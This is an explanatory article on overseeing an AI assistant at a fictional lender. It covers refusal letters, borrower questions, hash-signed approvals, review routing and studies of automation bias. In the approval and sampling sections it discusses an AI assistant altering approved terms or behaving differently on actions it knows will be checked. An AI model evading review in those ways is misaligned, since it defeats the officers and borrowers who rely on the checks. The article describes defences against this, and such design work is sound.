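The lender may offer the applicant $18,000 instead of $30,000, which changes what it has to explain. The definition of adverse action, reproduced in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, excludes a refusal if the lender makes a counteroffer and the applicant accepts or uses the credit. An applicant who takes the $18,000 therefore has no right under Regulation B to the reasons for not getting $30,000.

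If the applicant does not accept the offer, the refusal counts as adverse action. A lender that makes the offer on 10 December has until 10 March, 90 days later, to send the notice with its reasons. It does not have to keep the offer open for that long.

A combined letter avoids the second deadline. The CFPB's *Sample Form C-4* (2022) first says that the lender cannot offer credit on the requested terms and explains why, then gives the new terms and the time for accepting them. If the applicant doesn't reply, the lender doesn't have to send another notice. This is the safer option for a lender that automates its letters, which would otherwise have to track a refusal for three months.

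The counteroffer also needs its own authorisation. The assistant should submit the $18,000 loan through `propose_loan`, and the letter should go out only after the second officer has approved those terms. Otherwise the assistant could offer a loan that nobody has agreed to make. The letter should also avoid the sentence "The most we can lend you is $18,000", which is false because the cap allows a loan of about $24,700.

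### When the recorded reason is itself doubtful

The check shows that the letter matches the record, but not that the record describes how the lender reached its decision. For the 40% cap, the record is easy to connect to the decision, because anyone can repeat the division. This is harder for a refusal based on a credit score, because many factors contribute to the score and someone has to pick the principal ones.

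Regulation B's official comments describe two acceptable methods for choosing them. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants at or just above the passing score. The other uses the average for all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average. The two methods can disagree, as in this invented case:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the passing score | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
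|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 20 | 32 | 12 | 45 | 25 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 10 | 25 | 15 | 28 | 18 |

The first method ranks recent inquiries highest, while the second ranks length of credit history highest. With only two factors, the letter would probably list both. But if a model has fifteen factors and the letter has room for four, the letter could omit a factor that the other method would have included. An assistant passes the check if it repeats either list faithfully.

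Each factor in this example has its own points, but in a neural network the effect of one factor depends on the others. The lender can therefore only estimate how much each factor contributed, and the estimate depends on the method. The people who validate the scoring model should test that method. The assistant should never choose the reasons itself, because if it had only the file and the score, it would produce plausible reasons without any access to the calculation.

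Officers can also make the record inaccurate. An officer might refuse a loan because of a bad feeling about the applicant's employer but select "ratio over cap" from the menu because it is handy. The letter would then match the record but give the applicant the wrong reason.

There is no well-established error rate for language models that explain credit refusals. Mao and colleagues include plain-language explanations among the possible uses in consumer lending. They warn that models can make unsupported statements and may perform worse with long documents or specialised terms, both of which are common in loan files. These warnings support giving the assistant a short record, but their overview contains no measurements that a lender could use to estimate how many letters will be faulty.

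For a first estimate, the lender's staff could compare 300 of its own drafts with the recorded reasons, counting additions and omissions separately. Even if they found no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 1%, by the same approximation the lender would use for small loans. At that rate, a lender with 240 refusals a month might draft two or three wrong letters a month, which is a good reason to keep the check in place.

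### Questions about fees, rates and balances

The same separation works for the different questions borrowers ask after the loan is booked. The loan system supplies the fact, approved text supplies the wording, and the assistant works out which question the borrower is asking. Mao and colleagues suggest that an assistant could explain why a payment is pending or turn a complicated fee schedule into an example for one customer. Both uses are helpful and depend on a current figure from the right system.

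The borrower may not use the same terms as the lender. Suppose that ten days after the twelfth payment, the borrower asks, "How much do I owe?" The balance is about $15,200. To pay off the loan that day, the borrower must also pay about $50 in interest for the ten days and the 2% early repayment fee of $304, for a total of roughly $15,560. If the assistant quotes the balance and the borrower sends that amount, about $354 stays unpaid and the loan remains open. The assistant should ask which figure the borrower wants, or give both.

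The question "What is my rate?" has the same problem. The loan's interest rate is 12%, but if the lender had also deducted a $540 fee from the $18,000, the annual percentage rate, which includes such fees, would be about 13.3%. Either number could correctly be called a rate, so the approved text should label it as the interest rate or the annual percentage rate.

| Question | Source of the answer | When staff take over |
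|---|---|---|
| "Can I repay early, and what does it cost?" | The fee clause in the borrower's own contract; a payoff figure with an expiry date | The contract has unusual terms |
| "What is my rate?" | The interest rate and annual percentage rate in the loan documents | The borrower wants a different rate |
| "Has my payment arrived?" | The payment status, with the time of the look-up | The payment is missing or the bank has returned it |
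| "Why did you refuse me?" | The recorded reason | The applicant disputes it or asks for a review |

A message about payment status needs to include the time because the status can change within hours. "Your payment has arrived" may be wrong by the afternoon if the bank returns the payment, and the borrower could then face a late fee. The assistant could say "We received $400.40 this morning, and it has not cleared yet", which remains true even if the payment is later returned.

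In the EU, a firm generally has to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* explains that most of the Act's transparency duties kept their start date of 2 August 2026. In Colorado, the state's adopted rules expressly include loan servicing and debt collection in their definition of financial services, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). An assistant that tells a borrower when the next payment is due is probably little affected by that definition, but one that recommends who gets a payment plan may be helping to make a decision the rules cover.

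The assistant should hand the conversation to a person whenever the answer requires a decision or the systems hold conflicting information. Suppose the refused applicant writes, "But I paid off my car loan last month." If the lender counted that loan, the recorded ratio was too high. The assistant has not seen proof that the debt is gone, so it should not recalculate the ratio or tell the applicant that the lender made a mistake. It should pass the message to the first officer, who can check the debt and correct the figures. Reports of fraud, complaints of discrimination and signs that a borrower can't pay should also go straight to a person.

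The employee who takes over needs the full conversation. Mao and colleagues suggest that the assistant summarise it so that the customer need not repeat everything, but a summary may leave out the assistant's own mistake. If the assistant told a borrower that early repayment was free, the employee has to see that sentence before deciding whether the lender should waive the $304.

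## Designing the human approval step

At the fictional lender, the second officer approves loans, refusal letters and counteroffers before they take effect. Banks have long used a similar process for payments, called maker-checker or the four-eyes principle, in which one employee (the maker) enters a transaction and another (the checker) releases it. Here the assistant and the first officer together act as the maker, and the second officer is the checker.

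An assistant makes the checker's job harder because it can submit far more proposals than a person can, and because software could alter a proposal between approval and booking. PYMNTS reports that, to prevent such changes, finance chiefs are moving approval outside the AI system and tying it to the exact amount, recipient and account.

### From proposal to booking

A proposal moves through a fixed sequence of states, and the loan system refuses any change that the table doesn't list.

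| Change of state | Who or what causes it |
|---|---|
| New to proposed | The assistant, acting for the first officer |
| Proposed to checked | The gateway, if the policy engine returns "escalate" |
| Proposed to rejected | The gateway, if the engine returns "deny" |
| Checked to waiting | The loan system, after it stores the terms and finds an officer who may approve them |
| Waiting to approved or rejected | The second officer |
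| Waiting to expired | The loan system, after two working days |
| Approved to executed | The booking program, if the final checks pass |
| Approved to rejected | The gateway, if the final rule check fails |
| Approved to expired | The loan system, after seven days |

A proposal marked "rejected" or "expired" leaves the loan application undecided. If a $24,000 proposal expires because the second officer is ill, the 30-day limit under US law for notifying the applicant keeps running. The loan system should therefore return every rejected or expired proposal to the first officer, with the date by which the lender must notify the applicant.

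When nobody responds in time, the lender can let the proposal expire or pass it to someone else. *Human-in-the-Loop & Decision Rights*, a set of course notes on AI agents, calls expiry the safer default. The fictional lender's loan system does both, offering the proposal to another officer with the same authority after one working day and letting the proposal expire after two. Silence must never count as approval, and it shouldn't count as a refusal of the applicant either, because EU law would treat that as a refusal by software alone.

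### An approval for one exact loan

A note in the database that "proposal P-7731 is approved" isn't enough, because someone could edit P-7731 afterwards. The second officer has to approve the terms themselves. The approval program, which runs separately from the assistant, first writes them in a fixed format:

```
{
  "proposal": "P-7731",
  "action": "book_loan",
  "borrower": "A-1042",
  "amount_cents": 1800000,
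  "annual_rate": "0.1200",
  "months": 60,
  "account": "5520-1187"
}
```

The program then applies a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, a change of one digit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. The officer signs the fingerprint with a private key that nobody else can use. Before booking, the loan system rebuilds the text from the terms it is about to book, and it goes ahead only if

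H(terms about to be booked) = fingerprint the officer signed

where H is the hash function. The fixed format matters because "18000" and "18,000.00" are the same amount but have different fingerprints. *Faramesh* also converts each action to one standard form before checking it.

The table shows what happens when a program tries to use the $18,000 approval for four different bookings.

| Attempted booking | Would the credit rules allow it? | Does the fingerprint match? |
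|---|---|---|
| $18,000 to the same account | Yes, at a ratio of 37.0% | Yes |
| $30,000 to the same account | No, at 42.3% | No |
| $24,000 to the same account | Yes, at 39.7% | No |
| $18,000 to another account | Yes, at 37.0% | No |

The credit rules would stop the $30,000 booking even without a fingerprint. But the $24,000 loan is within both the cap and the second officer's authority limit, so only the fingerprint shows that the officer never approved it. The same is true of the account change, which is the one a thief would most want to make.

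An attacker with access to the approvals database could replace the stored fingerprint with one for $24,000, but could not sign it without the officer's private key. That key therefore has to stay out of reach of the assistant and its host application, for example on a hardware device that the officer touches for each approval.

A more serious weakness is the officer's screen. If it displays $18,000 while the program computes the fingerprint from a $24,000 record, the officer will approve the wrong amount and every later check will pass. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the EU's technical standards on payments, addresses the same problem by requiring a bank to tell the customer the amount and the payee and to generate a code specific to both. Any change to either invalidates the code. The bank must also protect the information the customer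 sees from tampering. The chapter doesn't cover loan approvals, but a lender can copy the design by computing the fingerprint from the same record that fills the screen.

For a batch of payments, the chapter ties the code to the total amount and the specified payees. A question submitted to the EBA mentions market concern about batch files with thousands of account numbers. A file's fingerprint works equally well for long and short files, and it also prevents substitutions that leave the total unchanged. If a batch contains $18,000 for one borrower and $12,000 for another, swapping the amounts changes neither the total nor the payees, but it changes the fingerprint. The officer still has to review each loan in the batch.

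*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a monitor for AI agents that offers approvals of this kind. In the paper's example, an agent emails a report to one person. If the agent edits the report after the approval, the monitor rejects the email. It also rejects a regenerated report with exactly the same text, because it treats the new copy as a different item. Similarly, if the assistant at the fictional lender withdraws and resubmits an $18,000 proposal, the resubmitted proposal needs a new approval because it has a new number.

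The proof shows that every protected action uses up one approval that matches it exactly. It assumes that the monitor handles one call at a time and cannot be bypassed. It does not cover the quality of the reviewer's judgement, so a careless approval counts as much as a careful one.

### Single use, expiry and the final check

Terms can match and the booking can still be wrong, because the approval may be old, already used, or based on facts that have changed. The officer's signature therefore covers a few more fields along with the fingerprint:

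```
{
  "fingerprint": "sha256:...",
  "approved_by": "second-officer",
  "rules_version": 43,
  "one_time": true,
  "expires": "2026-12-18T17:00"
}
```

*CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for combining security controls on AI agents, contains a similar permit for a payment. It also includes an idempotency key, which guards against repeated requests just as the lender's proposal numbers do.

How long an approval should last depends on the action. A payment that a program will send at once may need only a minute. A borrower needs time to read and sign the loan agreement, so the lender allows seven days. When the borrower has signed, the booking program takes these steps:

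1. It checks the officer's signature and the expiry time.
2. It recomputes the fingerprint.
3. It asks the gateway to run the current rules on current facts, including whether the officer still has the authority to approve this loan.
4. It marks the approval as used.
5. It books the loan.

If the policy engine is down at step 3, the loan stays approved but unbooked until the engine answers or the approval expires.

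A crash between steps 4 and 5 would use up the approval without producing a loan. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues accept that risk: their monitor marks the approval as used before the action starts and doesn't restore it if the action fails, because a failed call may have had an unnoticed effect. The lender can avoid the problem when booking loans, since its loan system can save both steps together or neither. It can't do that when releasing the money, which happens in a separate payment system. There it should mark the approval as used first and, after a failure, find out whether the payment went through before anyone approves another.

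The rule check at step 3 catches a new debt that pushes the ratio over the cap, but some changes matter without breaking a rule. Suppose the first officer corrects the applicant's monthly income from $5,000 to $4,700 after the second officer has approved the loan. The ratio on $18,000 rises from 37.0% to 39.4%, which is still within the cap, and the fingerprint still matches because the loan terms are the same. But the second officer might have hesitated at 39.4%. The lender can store the ratio the officer saw and return the proposal to the queue if the ratio has since risen by more than one percentage point.

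### What the officer sees

None of these checks helps an officer who misunderstands the terms. On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon and keep about $894 million of principal inside the bank. According to BTW Media, it also sent the principal to 315 lender accounts. Cadwalader's *When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough* explains that the bank's loan software released any payment as an external wire transfer unless someone overrode this default.

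Three Citibank employees had handled the transaction, under a "six-eye" version of maker-checker. BTW Media reports that all three thought filling in one field would keep the principal in the bank, although the operating instructions called for three fields. The final on-screen warning did not show the total amount or that principal would leave the bank. Citibank discovered the error the next day, but some lenders kept their share, and the bank won the resulting case over about $500 million only on appeal in September 2022, according to Mayer Brown's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win in 500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022).

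The case involved no AI. A better screen might have prevented it, but a fingerprint would not have, because the bank sent exactly what its employees had approved. At the fictional lender, the top of the second officer's screen shows the effect of the approval in plain words, and nothing leaves the lender by default.

| Part of the screen | What it shows for the $18,000 loan |
|---|---|
| Effect | "$18,000 will leave the lender for account 5520-1187. The borrower will owe 60 payments of $400.40." |
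| Documents and summary | The assistant's figure of $1,450 for other debts, beside the bank statement lines that add up to it |
| Rules | Ratio 37.0%, cap 40%; the loan fits as long as other debts are no more than $149.60 a month above the recorded figure |
| Missing data | No statement for a second bank account that appears in the transfers |
| History | The refused $30,000 proposal and the rule that blocked it |

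The source document should appear beside the summary because officers often won't bother to open another program to find it. The dollar margin in the "Rules" row is more useful than the ratio because the officer can compare it with the gap in the file. A second bank account could easily hide a car payment of $200 a month, which would put the loan over the cap. The lender could mark a rule as borderline whenever the margin is below $100 a month, or two percentage points of this applicant's income. A failed rule should appear on the screen only when the file has an approved exception, with the senior officer's reason next to it.

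The officer has four choices:

- **Approve** signs the terms on the screen.
- **Reject** closes the proposal and requires a reason.
- **Ask for more** sends a question to the first officer, such as what the second account contains. It pauses the two-day limit, but the lender can't pause the legal deadline for notifying the applicant.
- **Change** closes the proposal and opens a new one with the officer's terms.

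In the course notes, when a reviewer edits a draft, the application executes the edited version and logs both versions. That is reasonable for the course's example, a note about a customer meeting. For a loan, a reviewing officer's edit counts as that officer's own request, so a different officer must approve it.

### Whether to show the recommendation first

The officer's screen could also display the assistant's recommendation and its reasons. Showing them immediately saves time and can direct the officer to a problem, such as the second bank account. But an officer who has just read "approve, comfortable margin" may look for confirmation and miss the evidence against approval. This is automation bias, which IMDA calls a bigger concern as agents become more capable.

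Alternatively, the officer can record a view before seeing the assistant's recommendation. Some banks already use a similar check for payments, in which the checker retypes the amount from the source document without seeing the maker's entry. If the two entries differ, the system stops the payment. A loan officer could likewise enter the applicant's total debts and a provisional decision. The screen would then show the assistant's version and highlight any differences. If the officer enters $1,450 and the assistant recorded $1,150, the officer can catch the error before it affects the loan.

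Hiding the assistant's recommendation is difficult because the proposal itself reveals it. The assistant would not have proposed booking $18,000 if it recommended refusal. The lender therefore has to present the file neutrally, as an application for $18,000 awaiting a decision, and put files that the assistant would refuse in the same queue.

The method also takes longer, and a hurried officer can type a placeholder to make the recommendation appear. The lender could reserve it for refusals and for loans above $25,000, where a wrong decision does the most harm, and let the officer see everything at once for routine bookings. For refusals in the EU, a view that the officer recorded before seeing the recommendation is also good evidence that a person took part in the decision.

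### Which proposals go to a person

A lender with many proposals can't give each the same attention. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB suggests using uncertainty to decide which actions go to a person, along with criteria supervisors already use, such as reversibility. Pan also argues that firms should find out where a checkpoint catches real problems or changes the outcome, and where it only adds delay.

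The simplest criterion is the amount, which a program can read directly from the proposal. The lender already uses it to choose between the second officer and a senior officer. But a limit on the amount doesn't cover refusals, and it encourages loans just under the limit, such as $24,900.

Routing by exception focuses an officer's attention by sending only the files that break a rule or come close. It fails when the assistant's mistake makes a file look normal. If the assistant omits a $400 car loan, the file may appear well under the cap and never reach an officer.

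Routing by uncertainty is meant to catch such files, but how well it works depends on how the lender measures uncertainty. A language model can output a confidence of 95% for a figure it has misread. Disagreement between independent sources is a better signal. The gateway could hold a proposal if the income on the payslip doesn't fit the deposits in the bank statement, or if an ordinary extraction program and the assistant extract different totals from the same page.

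All these criteria can miss errors that nobody anticipated, so the lender also needs to review a random sample of the actions that meet none of them. Suppose there are 1,700 such actions a day, 1% of them are faulty, and officers check a random 5%. They will review 85 actions a day and find, on average, fewer than one of the 17 faulty ones. This stops few errors, but over 20 working days it should reveal about 17, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. The sampled actions can take effect before the review if they are harmless. A program outside the assistant's control should pick the sample, so that the assistant can't behave differently on the actions that will be checked.

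For the largest loans, the lender can require two approvers to sign the same fingerprint. Citibank's experience suggests that an extra approver adds little if everyone looks at the same unclear screen. Suppose each officer alone would miss one bad loan in ten. If they review the file independently, both will miss about one in a hundred, but if the second officer simply trusts the first, they will still miss one in ten. The loan system should therefore hide each officer's decision from the other until both have decided.

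A policy engine that returns only "escalate" can't express all of this. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, write the result of a check as

Eval(q, Π) = (d, Γ)

where q is the request, Π the set of policies, d the decision and Γ a set of obligations, meaning things that must happen as a condition of the decision. They work for a company called SuperAgentX AI, and the paper is a design proposal. For a $60,000 loan, the lender's engine might return "escalate" with two obligations, approval by two senior officers and a recorded view before each sees the recommendation. If the gateway receives an obligation it doesn't recognise, it should hold the proposal, because ignoring the obligation would remove a safeguard that somebody had asked for.

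### How many reviewers the lender needs

The fictional lender receives 600 applications a month, which a small team can handle. Consider a larger lender whose assistants propose 2,000 actions a day, of which 300 are consequential, such as bookings and refusals. Assume that each review takes 6 minutes and that a reviewer works 7 hours a day on reviews:

staff needed = reviews per day × minutes per review ÷ 60 ÷ 7

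| What the lender reviews | Reviews a day | Hours a day | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every proposed action | 2,000 | 200 | 28.6 |
| Only the 300 consequential actions | 300 | 30 | 4.3 |
| The 300, a second approver for 20 of them, and 5% of the other 1,700 | 405 | 40.5 | 5.8 |

Reviewing every action would take about 29 people, while reviewing only the consequential ones would take between 4 and 5. The random sample and the second approvals would add one or two more, a small increase that is worthwhile because it shows how the unreviewed actions turn out.

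Five reviewers provide 35 hours a day for an average of 30 hours of work, which leaves little slack. If one is ill, the other four have only 28 hours, and 20 proposals wait until the next day. Six minutes per review may also be too short. At 10 minutes each, the 300 reviews take 50 hours and need just over 7 people. A reviewer who keeps to 6 minutes handles 70 files a day, which may affect how many errors they catch.

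Published cost figures confirm that reviewers are expensive. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* puts human oversight at 70% to 75% of the variable run costs of a banking customer-service agent, and token costs, the fees for running the language model, at 20% to 25%. The letter in The Business Times cites McKinsey for the same oversight range.

Variable costs grow with the number of tasks. They exclude the agent's infrastructure and the staff who maintain it, which McKinsey counts as fixed costs. If fixed costs made up 40% of a lender's total, oversight would account for 42% to 45% of the total, not 70% to 75%. The higher range is also for customer service, where the mix of work differs from lending. For customer onboarding, McKinsey expects experts to review 10% to 20% of runs. The larger lender's 300 out of 2,000 is 15%, which falls within McKinsey's onboarding range.

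If oversight costs are proportional to the number of reviews, halving the reviews would cut variable costs by 35% to 37.5%, while halving the price of tokens would cut them by only 10% to 12.5%. A manager who needs to cut costs will therefore look at the reviewers first. McKinsey recommends redesigning the work so that fewer cases need a person and each review is simpler, which is safer than telling officers to hurry. For example, if 60 of the 300 proposals reach the queue with a document missing, the gateway could return them to the officer who prepared them. That would save 6 hours of review a day without shortening the reviews of the other 240.

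## How well human reviewers catch bad proposals

An approval step stops a bad loan only if the officer notices what is wrong with it. Officers who review a machine's recommendations can accept a wrong one (automation bias) or reject a sound one because they trust their own judgement more (algorithm aversion). Training officers to avoid one of these mistakes may make the other more likely.

The main lending studies tested models that output a score, a credit limit or loan terms, and none had officers check a language model's memo. A lender with a generative assistant can learn from these studies what to watch for, but it has to measure its own officers' catch rate, the share of wrong proposals they stop.

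### Lenders who could overrule the model

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran an early field experiment with 428 firms that sold goods on credit to almost 500,000 business customers. A scoring company's neural network recommended a credit limit for each customer. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the firms a slider for raising or lowering that limit, and told them to use it to apply their expertise and private information. Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more at the firms with the slider than at the others.

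Nearly all of the gain came from private companies without social media accounts, for which the model probably had the least information. The slider made no measurable difference for public companies or for private ones with social media accounts. It made late payment worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for, perhaps because the suppliers accepted more risk to win sales. The test lasted only two months, and this kind of credit carries no interest, so the 13% figure may not apply to a five-year consumer loan. Costello sat on the scoring company's advisory board.

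In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 18,490 small-business loans that 24 officers at a Chinese lender approved in 2024. A model recommended whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then spent about half an hour online with the applicant and made the final decision. The loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 if the lender had followed the model. However, the officers' changes reduced the value of about 43% of the loans.

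Loan officers added more value when their notes recorded information the model lacked, such as a family's willingness to help with repayment or the background to a lawsuit. They did worse with borrowers from their own hometown and when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues.

The figure for the model is an estimate, because nobody made the loans on its terms. The officers also lent more, about 162,000 yuan per loan compared with the 127,000 the model recommended, and a larger loan usually earns more if the borrower repays. Chen and colleagues had no data on refused applications, so their results don't show how many good applicants the officers turned away.

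*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) describes a field experiment that covered both approvals and refusals. Evaluators judged loan applications with an algorithm's help. They differed in how much information they had about the applicant and in whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. The joint decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone.

Lu told ASU News, in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), that the algorithm was already highly accurate, and that the improvement came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. Disagreeing with the algorithm too often made the decisions worse. Evaluators were best at judging when to disagree if the algorithm's reasons contradicted each other. They wrongly refused fewer good applicants without approving significantly more who later defaulted.

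Officers who improve on a model's recommendations may still do worse than a model when each works alone. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams compared the two in a randomised experiment on car loans (*Rise of the Machines*, 2025). The algorithm's loans had 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates. People matched it on simple, low-risk loans but did much worse on risky and complex ones.

### Reviewers who followed biased advice

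You can't tell from profits and defaults whether a reviewer would stop an unfair recommendation. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested this with 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that each participant chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. The bankers chose whom to lend to, and their pay depended on how much one of their chosen borrowers had returned in an earlier game.

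One group chose without help. A second used a "generic" model that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, and a third used a "fair" model that did not use either. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning had little effect, and participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without help, they had slightly favoured women, but with the generic model they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

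Participants also ignored a lot of good advice. Even when the model gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore see more algorithm aversion than automation bias, but there was some automation bias too, since the generic model still moved decisions in the direction of its bias. The stakes were low, with bankers earning an average of €4.40, and real lenders rarely choose between two applicants side by side.

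A recommendation can also change how much a reviewer cares about risk. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, recruited 2,140 people online to play either judges or officials who award government loans for home improvements. In the loan task, a risk score made participants better at predicting risk, but it also made them more cautious at every level of perceived risk, and they awarded 8.3% less aid. Showing the second officer a prominent ratio might similarly lead the officer to refuse loans with a ratio of 39%, which the lender's policy allows. The participants were not loan officers, though Green and Chen cite evidence that financial professionals share some of these biases.

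The same researchers ran an earlier experiment in 2019, in which 732 people each estimated the risk of default for 40 real loans. People who saw an algorithm's estimate did better than those who didn't, but worse than the algorithm alone. People did best when they gave their own estimate first and could revise it after seeing the algorithm's. They closed 82% of the gap between unaided people and the algorithm, compared with 68% for people who saw its estimate from the start. This supports having officers record a view before they see the assistant's recommendation, although the difference in accuracy was small.

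### What makes reviewers better or worse

Heavy workloads make review less effective, though the measured effect is modest. In the Chinese study, officers added less value during their two busiest hours of the day and on working days around holidays. The loss in the busy hours was about 0.23% of the amount lent. These officers had half an hour with each applicant, so the figure is weak evidence of how workload affects a reviewer who has six minutes for a file.

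Reviewers may also relax when errors are rare. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, found that recruiters were more likely to let the AI do the work when its advice was very good. A better assistant could therefore leave a lender with more undetected errors. Suppose an upgrade cuts wrong proposals from 15 in 300 to 10, but the officers become less careful and catch 30% of them instead of 60%. They would then approve 7 wrong proposals instead of 6.

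None of these experiments isolates the effect of fluent wording, which is a particular concern with language models. Wang and colleagues' evaluators benefited from contradictions in the algorithm's reasons, but a fluent memo may contain none. If the assistant misreads the applicant's debts, every sentence of its memo will be consistent with the wrong figure. The officer can find the error only by comparing the memo with the bank statement.

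Asking the assistant to explain itself may not help reviewers catch bad proposals. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article also mentions that millions of users have easily spotted ChatGPT's factual errors, but this doesn't show how many errors they miss.

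Holding officers accountable for results has mixed effects. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began weighting default rates and the number of approvals equally when evaluating its officers. Officers then made better use of what they learned from applicants, and hometown ties did less damage, but algorithm aversion and fatigue did more. Chen and colleagues compared the two halves of the year without a control group, so something else may have changed too.

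Feedback on loan outcomes can mislead officers in training. In the 2019 experiment, one group learned after each estimate whether the borrower had defaulted. That group did worse than people who saw only the algorithm's estimate, because many began to guess extreme values such as 0%. A sound loan can default by bad luck, so an officer learns little from a single outcome. Feedback on whether the officer noticed a missing debt is more useful, because the answer is definite and available the same day.

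### The argument over required oversight

Ben Green argues that laws requiring human oversight can make a weak system look acceptable and shift the blame for its errors to a reviewer who had little chance of catching them. In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) concludes that firms should use people to monitor AI only where someone has proved that this prevents harm in that specific case.

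The Joint Research Centre's experiment supports the first criticism with respect to discrimination. A professional made every decision, with a warning about the generic model, but the bias still affected the decisions. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the experiment for the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. A lender therefore can't justify a biased scoring model by pointing to the officer who reviews its results. The field studies support the critics less, because lenders with discretion to overrule a model improved its results on average.

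None of these studies measured who took the blame for a mistake, but the concern is reasonable. If the second officer approves a bad loan after a six-minute review, the log contains the officer's name but not the name of the manager who set the pace. The lender can reduce this problem by recording how much time it allowed for each review.

Defenders of oversight reply that reviewers have information the AI lacks. This is their best-supported argument, and it fits the results of both Costello and Chen, as well as evidence from medicine. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists did no better on average when they saw an AI's predictions, but improved when they received contextual information that the AI didn't have.

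The fictional lender's second officer reads the same file as the assistant and never meets the applicant, and so has little private information. The first officer is better placed to learn that the applicant is about to change jobs. If the lender wants the second officer to have such information, it should ask the first officer to record what the applicant said, and it should give the second officer time to phone with questions.

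A second defence is that people handle unusual cases better. They seem to help when the file lacks an important fact or when the model's reasons conflict, but not simply because a case is complicated. In the car-loan experiment, human underwriters did worst on complex loans. In China, officers added less value when a borrower already had loans elsewhere.

The remaining arguments concern appeal and accountability. *Better together*, an article on fairness and the AI Act, notes that the EU's highest court has linked human intervention to fair treatment, including in the SCHUFA case. An applicant may deserve an answer from a person who can change the decision, regardless of how many errors that person catches. An appeal can also supply the kind of private information that helped officers in the field studies, such as proof that a car loan is paid off. Pan writes in The Business Times that a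 checkpoint may still be necessary for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene.

Walter's test is more useful as a rule about evidence: the lender can keep the approval step, but it shouldn't tell its board or a supervisor that officers catch the assistant's mistakes until it has measured how many they catch. The test is too strict if it means removing the second officer until a study proves that officers help, because the lender would have even less protection in the meantime.

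### Why a low rejection rate proves little

Suppose the larger lender's officers review 300 proposals in a day, and 15 of them (5%) are wrong. The number of wrong proposals they approve is

missed errors = n × e × (1 − c)

where n is the number of proposals, e the share that are wrong and c the catch rate. With a catch rate of 60%, the officers stop 9 and approve 300 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 6. Over 20 working days that adds up to 120 wrong loans, letters and other actions.

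The lender can count the 9 rejections in its log, but it can't see the 6 mistakes. It may therefore be tempted to judge the review by its rejection rate, which is 3%. In each row of this table, the officers reject 9 of 300 proposals:

| Wrong proposals | Wrong ones rejected | Sound ones rejected | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| 90 | 9 | 0 | 81 |
| 15 | 0 | 9 | 15 |

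In the first row, the officers are careful and the assistant is fairly good. In the third, the assistant is poor and the officers miss nine out of ten errors. In the last, the officers reject only sound proposals, which harms nine customers and stops no errors. The rejection rate is 3% in all four rows, so a low rate does not prove that the proposals are good or that the officers are careless.

A change in the rejection rate is equally hard to interpret. If rejections fall from 9 to 5 a day after an update, the assistant may have improved, or the officers may have started to trust it too much.

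### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

To calculate the catch rate, the lender needs proposals it knows are wrong, which it can plant in the queue. An employee outside the review team copies a closed case, changes the applicant's details and introduces one error, such as leaving a $400 car loan out of the assistant's summary while keeping the payment in the bank statement. The loan system keeps a list of the planted proposals, hidden from reviewers, and the booking program blocks anything on it. Officers should know that the lender plants errors, but not which files contain them. After the officer decides, the screen shows the error.

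Suppose the lender plants one error a day for 20 working days and the officers catch 12. The measured catch rate is 60%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 36% to 81%. If the true rate were 36%, officers would catch 12 or more of the 20 errors only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 81%, they would catch 12 or fewer equally rarely.

With 15 wrong proposals a day, the officers could therefore be approving anywhere from about 3 to about 10 of them. If the lender planted 200 errors and the officers caught 120, the interval for their catch rate would narrow to about 53% to 67%. Those 200 reviews would take the officers 20 hours at six minutes each.

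Twenty planted errors are far too few to compare individual officers. If five officers see four each, one may catch all four and another only two just by luck. A lender that disciplines the second officer on that evidence will probably lead all of them to reject more proposals, including sound ones. The lender should also plant some correct files and count how many the officers reject, so that it can detect this.

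How the lender plants errors also affects the measured catch rate. If it plants too many, officers will expect them and look harder than usual, which will make the rate too high. Invented errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, so the lender should copy mistakes the assistant has made, including well-written summaries that omit an important fact.

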